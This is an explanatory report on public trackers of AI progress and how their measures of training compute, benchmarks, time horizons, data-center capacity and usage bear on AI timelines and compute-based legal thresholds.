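# Public trackers of AI progress and what they say about timelines

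## What AI trackers measure and who runs them

An AI tracker is a project that repeatedly publishes the same measure of artificial intelligence so that readers can see how it changes. Some trackers follow what goes into AI systems, such as chips, electricity and money. Others follow how well the systems do on tests, or how many people and firms use them. Any of these quantities can serve as an indicator, meaning that people take it as evidence about how fast AI is advancing.

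Many readers of trackers want a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or impact. A timeline might give the year by which AI could do nearly all the work that people now do at a computer, or a probability for each of several years. Forecasters rely on few trackers. For example, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Its source list has a heading for only one data provider, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, with four entries under it.

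Trackers pay most attention to frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. The label expires quickly. In 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit METR, applied it to o3, a model that its developer, OpenAI, has since overtaken several times. (A developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models.)

### Units and terms

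Compute is the calculation that computers do, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* sets the threshold for a "large-scale" model at 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers lists the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At that speed, a single chip would need about 19 months to reach the threshold. Because chips differ in speed, trackers often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

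A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Some trackers combine many benchmarks into one number per model, called a capability index. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart, so flat scores after that point are not evidence that AI has stopped improving. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), reports that AI performance on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year.

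Several of these quantities grow fast enough that trackers report a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a doubling time of nine months for new global AI computing capacity, which would mean 16-fold growth in three years. Small differences in doubling time matter a lot over that period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives seven months for the length of task that AI can complete, which would mean about 35-fold growth.

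On a chart sixteen centimeters high with an ordinary scale, the first eighteen months of the nine-month example fill only the bottom quarter and the last nine months fill the top half, so the curve seems to explode at the end wherever the chart stops. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, here four centimeters, and the curve becomes a straight line. A straight line therefore means growth by a constant factor, and an upward bend means that the doubling time has shortened. Sizes are harder to see on this scale because the first four centimeters stand for an increase of 1 unit and the last four for an increase of 8.

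Growth rates often come with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that shows how uncertain an estimate is. A method that produces 90% intervals should capture the true value about nine times in ten. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, the lower rate compounds to 64-fold growth and the upper rate to 216-fold. The interval reflects only the uncertainty included in the calculation, so it would not show that the data lacked a training run a developer had kept secret.

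### Counts, estimates and extrapolations

Trackers publish direct counts, modeled estimates and extrapolations, sometimes all on one page, and the evidence weakens in that order.

A benchmark score is counted directly rather than inferred from other data. For example, the company Artificial Analysis runs models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each model gets three attempts per task, and an automatic test passes or fails each one, so a model that passes 99 of the 198 attempts scores 50%. Chance has some effect on the score. Even if all the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 50% would run from about 43% to 57%, and the real interval is probably wider because three attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. People can also disagree about what the score means for real work.

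The number of chips in a data center is usually an estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its data center database, lists Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, at 199,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images show the site's cooling towers, including seven at one building, and an Epoch AI model converts their number and size into cooling capacity. Its analysts use that capacity to work out how much electricity the computers can draw, and then how many chips there are, based on an assumption about which chips Google was installing at the time.

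The tower count is about as reliable as a benchmark score, but the conversions are less reliable. For the building with seven towers, the model's estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. But based on manufacturers' specifications, a site's true capacity could be twice or half the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could check the model's predictions against other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Dates involve more guesswork. Over half of Omaha's 199,000 belongs to a third building that looked almost complete in mid-May 2026. Epoch AI treats it as running from June 30, reasoning that little construction work remained.

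The same entry has a projection of 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. This depends on a fourth and a fifth building, and in May 2026 the land for them was empty. Epoch AI expects them because the site has room. It assumes that the fourth will take as long to build as the third did, and that the fifth will follow about six months later. It must also be assuming better chips, since computing capacity rises four and a half times in the projection while power rises by only two thirds. If Google changed its plans, the 2028 figure would be wrong, though the tower count would not be affected.

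Many extrapolations in the debate about AI simply continue a trend line. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) do this with the revenue of frontier developers, which has been growing at least threefold a year, or roughly tenfold every two years. The whole generative AI market earns about a thousandth of what the world economy produces, so three more tenfold increases over six years would make it as large as the world economy is today. You and Bye call the exercise very naive and "not really a reasonable forecast". They use it only to argue that either the growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy.

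Some well-known numbers involve measurement, estimation and extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 50% time horizons for a series of models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to counts of successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks. Anyone who extends the trend across models to 2028 is extrapolating. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

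### From an indicator to a date

Forecasters need further assumptions to get a date from any of these numbers, and the assumptions differ with the kind of indicator. Compute and money are inputs. They bear on timelines because developers have made better models by using more of both, and You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute produces better AI. A forecaster still has to assume how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and how much ability the stated level requires. Benchmark scores and time horizons are outputs, so they avoid the first of those assumptions but require another, that success on test tasks carries over to real work. METR gives reasons to doubt this. Its tasks mostly come from software and related fields, the human comparison is closer to a new hire than to an experienced employee, and most jobs involve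 other people and goals that no program can score. Usage is an effect, so it comes closest to economic impact, but usage and revenue grow both when models improve and when existing models reach more customers. You and Bye expect the growth from reaching more customers to slow after a few years, so a forecaster who extends the curve has to assume how much of the growth came from better models.

These assumptions often affect a forecast more than the data do. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) accepts that METR's trend is a reason to raise the chance of AI fully automating AI research by 2033, but concludes that the absence of unusually fast progress that year outweighs it. Someone with the same METR chart but a different view of what counts as unusually fast could reach the opposite conclusion.

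### The main trackers

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps the widest range of databases, including one of more than 3,200 AI models going back to 1950. Stanford HAI compiles the AI Index, a yearly book-length report now in its ninth edition, partly from other organizations' data. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by their answers to fixed questions. Visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better answer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the public ranking.

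Three companies that sell AI publish usage indexes, which are repeated reports on how people use AI, based on a developer's own records. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on conversations with its Claude models and a survey of users. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* is part of a series called Signals. Microsoft estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, and does so every quarter, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). Microsoft starts from its own usage records and adjusts for factors such as market share and internet access, as its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains.

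Official statistics come from surveys rather than usage logs. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a survey of US businesses on whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months. The results represent all US businesses with employees, except farms, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

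| Tracker | Run by | What it tracks | Updated | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI databases | Epoch AI, a nonprofit | Compute, chips, data centers, capability, company finances | Rolling | Public documents, satellite images, benchmark results |
| Time horizons | METR, a nonprofit | Length of task that models can complete | Irregularly, model by model | Its own tests of models and timings of human experts |
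| AI Index | Stanford HAI, a university institute | Research, capability, economy, policy, opinion | Yearly | Largely outside providers, among them Epoch AI, LinkedIn and McKinsey |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, a company | Model capability on nine benchmarks | As it adds models | Its own test runs |
| Arena rankings | Arena, a company | Which model's answers people prefer | Rolling | Visitors' votes |
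| Economic Index | Anthropic, a developer | What people use Claude for | Every few months | Sampled conversations and a user survey |
| Signals | OpenAI, a developer | How people and businesses use ChatGPT | Regularly | ChatGPT usage records |
| AI diffusion report | Microsoft, a developer | Share of working-age people using AI | Quarterly | Microsoft usage records, adjusted |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Census Bureau, a US agency | Share of US businesses using AI | Every two weeks | Firms' answers |

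This table has fewer separate measurements than rows. The AI Index takes data from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures, so two trackers that agree may be reporting the same measurement.

Publishing the same measure repeatedly is also hard because the trackers keep improving their methods. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new values in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so the change disrupted the series only mildly. Anthropic used to study a seven-day sample for each report and now samples conversations every day.

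The Census survey changed more. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of three US surveys, it has included a question about AI since September 2023. Until November 2025, the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers AI used in any business function. A firm that used AI only to draft emails could truthfully have answered no in October 2025 and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

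## How AI progress has been measured since 2016

Over the past ten years, people have tracked AI progress by counting expert predictions, benchmark records, startups, arithmetic operations, hours of human work and users. They have kept changing measures, often because the old one stopped being informative or nobody could collect it any longer.

### Predictions, records and startups

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, by Stone, Brooks and colleagues, appeared in September 2016 as the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans to report on AI periodically for a century. The panel spent a year forecasting how AI might affect life in a typical North American city, in areas such as transportation, health care and education, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*. Readers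 in 2017 could not use the report to tell whether AI was speeding up, because it did not measure progress over time.

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers about when they expected AI to outperform people. Repeating such a survey with the same questions tracks how researchers' beliefs change over time, which can happen without any change in what AI can do.

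On June 20, 2017, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced a project to measure AI progress using test results. In the announcement, *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, he asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was. EFF had found no good single place to look up the best scores on well-defined tests, so it built one. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) divides the field into problems, such as answering questions about photographs, and lists tests for each problem and dated scores for each test. Eckersley and Nasser merged collections that others had made for single subfields and typed in more scores from research papers.

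Progress was very uneven. AI systems already played most Atari video games better than people did, but writing a program from an ordinary description was "a very unsolved problem". Eckersley and Nasser also listed the unmet goal of building a single system that could do everything in the notebook that AI could already do.

Later that year, the One Hundred Year Study launched the AI Index on November 30, Stanford News (2017) reported. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who conceived it, said that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. Much of the data in the first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), covered activity around AI. The Irish Times' *Trends in AI indicate steady increase in jobs, research, investment* reported that the number of active US startups developing AI had grown 14-fold since 2000 and yearly venture investment in them sixfold.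 The number of startups grew about 17% a year, which is fast for an industry but is little evidence of what their products could do.

The Index had a steering committee and a hired project manager from the start, and it is still running. Its early numbers need careful interpretation, though. The second edition, AI Index's *Artificial intelligence index* (2018), acknowledged that the 2017 data leaned heavily toward North America because the project had few partners elsewhere.

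### Counting arithmetic

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* proposed measuring AI progress by training compute, which has a fixed unit. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Algorithms and data also drive progress, but OpenAI considered both hard to track and compute "unusually quantifiable". It counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the capacity of the biggest data center, because it expected that number to correlate best with how powerful the best models are.

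OpenAI's chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* runs from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 Go program that took about 300,000 times as much compute to train. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, and usually assumed that the chips ran at a third of top speed. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, which gives about 5 × 10^17 operations by the second method. The first method gives 7% less. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Even if both ends of the chart were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the increase would still be over 30,000-fold.

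The choice of systems and dates mattered much more. OpenAI originally put the doubling time at 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* still quotes that figure and notes that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast". OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, while three years at OpenAI's rate would have meant about a 1,500-fold increase.

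*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger set of 123 systems and fitted separate trend lines to ordinary and unusually large models.

| Estimate | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | about 12-fold |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | OpenAI's plus 7 | over 2 years | under 1.5-fold |
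| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | about 4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | about 2-fold |

OpenAI's figure fit the years it covered but poorly predicted the next three. For roughly the same period, September 2012 to December 2017, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues think that a few companies with large budgets broke away from the main trend in late 2015, so fitting a single line to all the models up to 2017 overstated the growth rate. They were not confident in this split, which they had first made by intuition, and they warned that the slower growth among large models might be noise. Epoch AI's current estimate for frontier language models since 2020, fivefold a year, implies a doubling time of about five months. It covers a different set of models,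 but it gives little support to the idea of a lasting slowdown.

### Measurement becomes a job

Six of Epoch AI's seven founders wrote the 2022 paper. They had published a dataset in 2021, and Epoch dates its founding to April 2022 and announced itself that June. *Announcing Epoch* states the founders' aim of clarifying when and how AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. By early 2023 they had 13 staff and a $1.96 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, so they no longer had to fit maintaining the data around other jobs.

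METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center. It announced its split from the center on September 19, 2023, and took its present name on December 4. On December 16 it offered a bounty for ideas, specifications and working versions of difficult tasks for AI agents, models that carry out work on their own over many steps. METR chose to measure the work that a model can finish.

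### Why series break

EFF's notebook lapsed early, and nobody has updated it since 2017. It depended on people entering scores by hand and on outside researchers, whom EFF had asked to contribute. It probably lapsed because people stopped putting in that effort, but the archived page gives no reason, and the project did have support from Open Philanthropy.

Papers with Code collected the same kind of data on a much larger scale until its owner shut it down. The site, launched in 2018, linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked reported scores on leaderboards. Authors and third parties could add results. Within about a year, it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. It joined Facebook AI in December 2019, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*. Its founders told users it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

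Papers with Code went offline in July 2025 without warning users, according to a post by TIB, a German national library, reproduced on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the loss of old benchmark tables and third-party links as not fully recoverable, but Coursera notes that the data remains public. The two accounts are compatible, because an archive can preserve old scores without anyone adding new ones. TIB, for instance, had imported benchmark data from the site in 2021.

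Hugging Face offered a successor to Papers with Code, but its leaderboards only included models available on its platform, which excluded many papers that report a score without releasing a model. In 2026 one of its engineers, nielz_r (2026), began rebuilding the original using AI agents that read papers and compile leaderboards, while checking the results personally. A commenter who says they managed Papers with Code at Meta wrote that Meta had let it "rot".

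Saturation can end a series even when it is run well. Eckersley and Nasser recorded a case in 2017. AI systems had solved bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple reading question, when given 10,000 training examples of each kind. Only the version with 1,000 examples of each kind still left room for improvement. A tracker can switch to that version to keep recording progress, but the new scores cannot continue the old series.

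Compute series have a different weakness: they rely on information that developers can stop publishing. OpenAI's 2018 chart included only systems whose creators had given enough information to estimate their training compute. In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of the model's technical report.

Developers also withdraw models, and then nobody outside the company can run them on new tests. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 20,575 language-research papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026 the companies had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34% of the papers, and all of those used in 1,348 papers. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version, so a model that still runs under the same name may not be the one the researchers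 tested. This matters for trackers because they usually repair a broken series by running old models on the new tasks. Open-weight models are less exposed to this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

### The measures of 2025

Three kinds of measure became prominent in 2025, and each avoids some of these problems. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, so when models finish the existing tasks too easily, METR can add longer ones without changing the unit, although changing the tasks still affects the estimates.

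Usage indexes cannot saturate in the way a test does, but a developer could end its series at any time.

Epoch AI's satellite tracking depends less on disclosure, because developers need buildings and cooling equipment even for models they keep secret. But it measures a site's capacity, and a data center can be used to train several models or to answer users' questions. In 2018, OpenAI chose to measure compute per model instead, and noted that running models already took more compute than training them.

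### What a reader can compare across the decade

Training compute offers the best comparison between 2016 and 2026 because an operation is the same unit in both years. Over ten years, even large errors in the estimates have a limited effect on estimated yearly growth. If the first and last estimates in a ten-year series were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, total growth would be wrong by a factor of nine but yearly growth by only about 25%. True growth of fivefold a year would then look like fourfold or sixfold. The comparison requires the same kind of model in both years, such as the largest of each year, and it leaves out improvements in algorithms.

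Counts of US startups and investment can also be compared across the decade if the definitions have stayed the same. Worldwide totals are less reliable for this comparison, since some of the apparent growth after the 2017 AI Index could come from better coverage of other countries.

No comparable series covers capability over the whole period. The systems that set records in 2016 mostly did one kind of task, so a Go program has no meaningful score on a test of office work. A current model's score on an old, saturated test shows only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure. METR's time horizon series goes back to 2019, which is unusually far for a measure of capability, but it mostly concerns software. The record of usage is even shorter. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the Census Bureau's question about AI dates from September 2023. The change of wording in 2025 then split the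 Census series in two.

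## Estimating the computing power used to train models

Epoch AI counts the compute used in every stage of training that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Those stages are pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the later training that makes it useful. The later training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results.

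Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to answer people. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model performs about two operations per parameter when answering and about six in training. Total inference compute therefore exceeds training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. Research compute is used for experiments, including failed ones.

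The size of a data center is a measure of how fast it can compute, not how much computing it has done. If Google used all 199,000 H100-equivalents at its Omaha site to train one model, at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, they would complete 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Nobody can tell from the size of the site whether Google has done this, or how many times.

One training run can also be a small part of a developer's computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI. On the same assumptions about speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $210 million, or 2% of the quarter's spending. So a developer's total compute can grow quickly while its individual training runs stay the same size.

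### Epoch AI's models database

Epoch AI adds a model to its database if reliable documents show that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, if it learns from data, and if someone actually trained it. Staff find models through news coverage, developers' announcements, benchmarks and highly cited papers. They usually add prominent releases within days, but others can take months. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch favors the one trained with the most compute. This suits studies of the largest training runs, but it would bias an estimate of the average.

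About 30% of the entries also count as notable. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations or more than a million monthly users, achieved the best performance of its time on a recognized benchmark, or is historically significant. It also qualifies if it cost over $1 million to train and at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far. Staff can add others at their discretion.

Each record has fields for the developer, release date, parameters, training data, chips, training time and compute, with notes on how the analyst reached the figures. Many fields are empty. Of 3,731 models, 64% have a parameter count, 38% have a figure for training compute and 15% have a training time. Only 63 models have a figure for utilization, the share of the chips' top speed that went into training.

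Epoch AI grades each record by how far off its figures might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Since June 2024, it has defined these grades as 90% confidence intervals, so a "Speculative" estimate of 10^26 FLOP has a 90% interval of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

In the database, a "frontier model" is one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out, though an older overview page uses the top ten. The frontier trend therefore leaves out very capable models with modest training runs, as well as models whose compute nobody can estimate.

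### The two formulas

The first method counts operations from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, adding four more.

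The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many current models send each token through only part of the network. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the ratio of active to total parameters at roughly 1 to 8 for GPT-4 and 1 to 30 for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Using Kimi K2's total parameters in the formula would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

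The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is always below 100%, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. A chip's top speed also depends on the number format. The H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so guessing the wrong format throws the estimate off by about a factor of two.

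Epoch AI works through both methods for Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023. The model is old and tiny by current standards, but Meta published nearly all the inputs. It has 70 billion parameters, all active, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

The second formula uses the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported on Nvidia's A100, which has a top speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have done 1.93 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilization, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 operations.

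The two results differ by only 9%, partly because the guess about utilization was good. The second formula would have given 5.8 × 10^23 at 30% utilization and 9.7 × 10^23 at 50%. Meta's headline figure of 3.3 million chip-hours covered the whole Llama 2 family, so an analyst who used it for this one model would have nearly doubled the estimate.

### When developers keep the inputs secret

Suppose an analyst knows a model's parameter count to within a factor of two and its number of training tokens to within a factor of three. If the two errors are independent, the product of the two numbers is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7. If both errors are in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of six.

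Errors in the parameter and token counts are often in the same direction, because developers tend to train larger models on more data. An analyst who doesn't know the number of tokens will usually assume some ratio of tokens to parameters. The parameter count then enters the formula twice, so doubling it quadruples the estimate.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model sizes on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of its models that year had used less than a third of that amount. Nesov revisited his guess in a comment on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The table applies the first formula to both sets of numbers.

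| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Together, these two modest-looking changes cut the estimate by a factor of four. Nesov had also assumed 8-bit training and now thinks 16-bit is more likely. The guess about size depended partly on how much Anthropic earns on each token it sells and how efficiently its chips run, so a wrong assumption about profit margins can make the estimated number of operations wrong. The revised figures are still guesses, chosen to fit the new information.

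Other clues are no more reliable. The commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the size of an OpenAI model known as Spud from the memory of the chips it would probably run on. The estimate is 6 to 7 trillion total parameters, or 12 to 15 trillion if OpenAI stored them in a more compact format. The commenter thinks the larger size is less likely because it would be such a big jump from GPT-5.

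Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to estimate. The model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them, so training compute also includes inference, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts it made.

### The trend and its missing end

The most relevant trend figure is still Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with an interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI's broader 2024 analysis of all notable models found 4.1-fold growth a year, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6, which is a doubling time of just under six months.

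These intervals are far narrower than the ones for single models because random errors largely cancel out across many models and several years. Shared errors do not cancel, but they don't affect the growth rate if they change every estimate by the same factor. If only the 2026 estimates were four times too high, true growth since 2020 would be about fourfold a year, at the bottom of the interval.

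The bigger problem is that the series includes few recent models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that none of the compute figures for leading models came directly from the developers, and that almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough outside estimate. So the fivefold rate is well supported for the early 2020s, but applying it to late 2026 is mostly extrapolation.

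Ritchie wants developers to publish the total computing power used to train each model, which they could do immediately because they already need the figure for regulatory reporting. One reader replied that companies would count operations in different ways. This is a fair objection, since an 8-bit operation uses fewer computing resources than a 16-bit one, but a published total with a stated number format would still be much better than a speculative estimate.

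### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with under 10^26 operations. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Public estimates, which outsiders can rarely check, had typically been too high. Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to design and train models, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

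Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Two years of growth at fivefold per year would bring that to nearly 10^27, about ten times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under.

This does not refute Epoch AI's trend, which follows the largest training runs, and other developers may well have reached 10^27. Kaplan gave an upper limit for most of one company's models, not a figure for each. Nesov points out that this is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. But Kaplan's statement does show that a model can be among the most capable while using far less compute than the largest training runs. A forecaster who infers a model's ability from its training compute, or the reverse, could therefore be badly wrong.

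The claim that algorithms dominated progress fits best if leading models' training compute has been growing more slowly than Epoch AI's published trend of fivefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings and fivefold growth is 2.3, so if compute grew at Epoch AI's rate, algorithms would provide just over half of the combined progress. If training compute only doubled each year, they would provide 72%. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses 60% to 80%. Estimates of efficiency also depend on estimates of compute, so if the compute figures were too high, analysts have been attributing some algorithmic progress to compute.

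Small experiments suggest slower algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

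However, their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and they left out reinforcement learning. Many improvements help much more at large scale than at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. If real techniques behave like this, some "algorithmic" progress appears only because developers also scaled up, and the gains can't be cleanly divided between algorithms and computing power.

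Whether AI progress comes from more compute or better training methods matters for timelines because, as Ritchie argues, chip factories, data centers and power grids take years to build, while a better method can spread much faster. Construction times limit progress that depends on more compute, but if methods drive progress, AI could advance faster than charts of training compute suggest.

### Compute for research

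Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, quadrupling research compute with the same amount of labor makes progress about 1.9 times as fast.

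METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more research compute to keep its AI-assisted researchers supplied, and that AI's share falls below half once the calculation allows for this. The exponents in the calculation are assumptions, but the basic point holds as long as experiments are a bottleneck.

If this reply is right, compute is still a useful indicator, but the quantity that matters is different from the one in the models database. A forecaster who accepts the reply should pay more attention to a developer's total compute and how much of it goes to research. Developers mostly keep that split private too, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's own split at one point in time.

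### Legal thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 机器之心.

Analysts used to worry mainly that fixed thresholds would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would either have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time.

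Anthropic's disclosure points to the opposite failure, since a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world at their release. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), covers Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving, though the claim of greater efficiency also promotes Anthropic.

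*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and adding other metrics as the technology changes. At this stage, flagging a model unnecessarily does much less harm than missing one that needs examination, which favors a low threshold. But any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about fifteen months, so lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only those fifteen months of progress.

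## Tracking data centers and chips from public evidence

Training runs are often secret, but the buildings that house the chips are visible from above. Epoch AI's data centers hub, the free online database that contains the Omaha entry, estimates how much electricity and computing power each large site can supply. It opened in November 2025 with 13 US sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site is one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that run specialized AI hardware and share an owner or operator.

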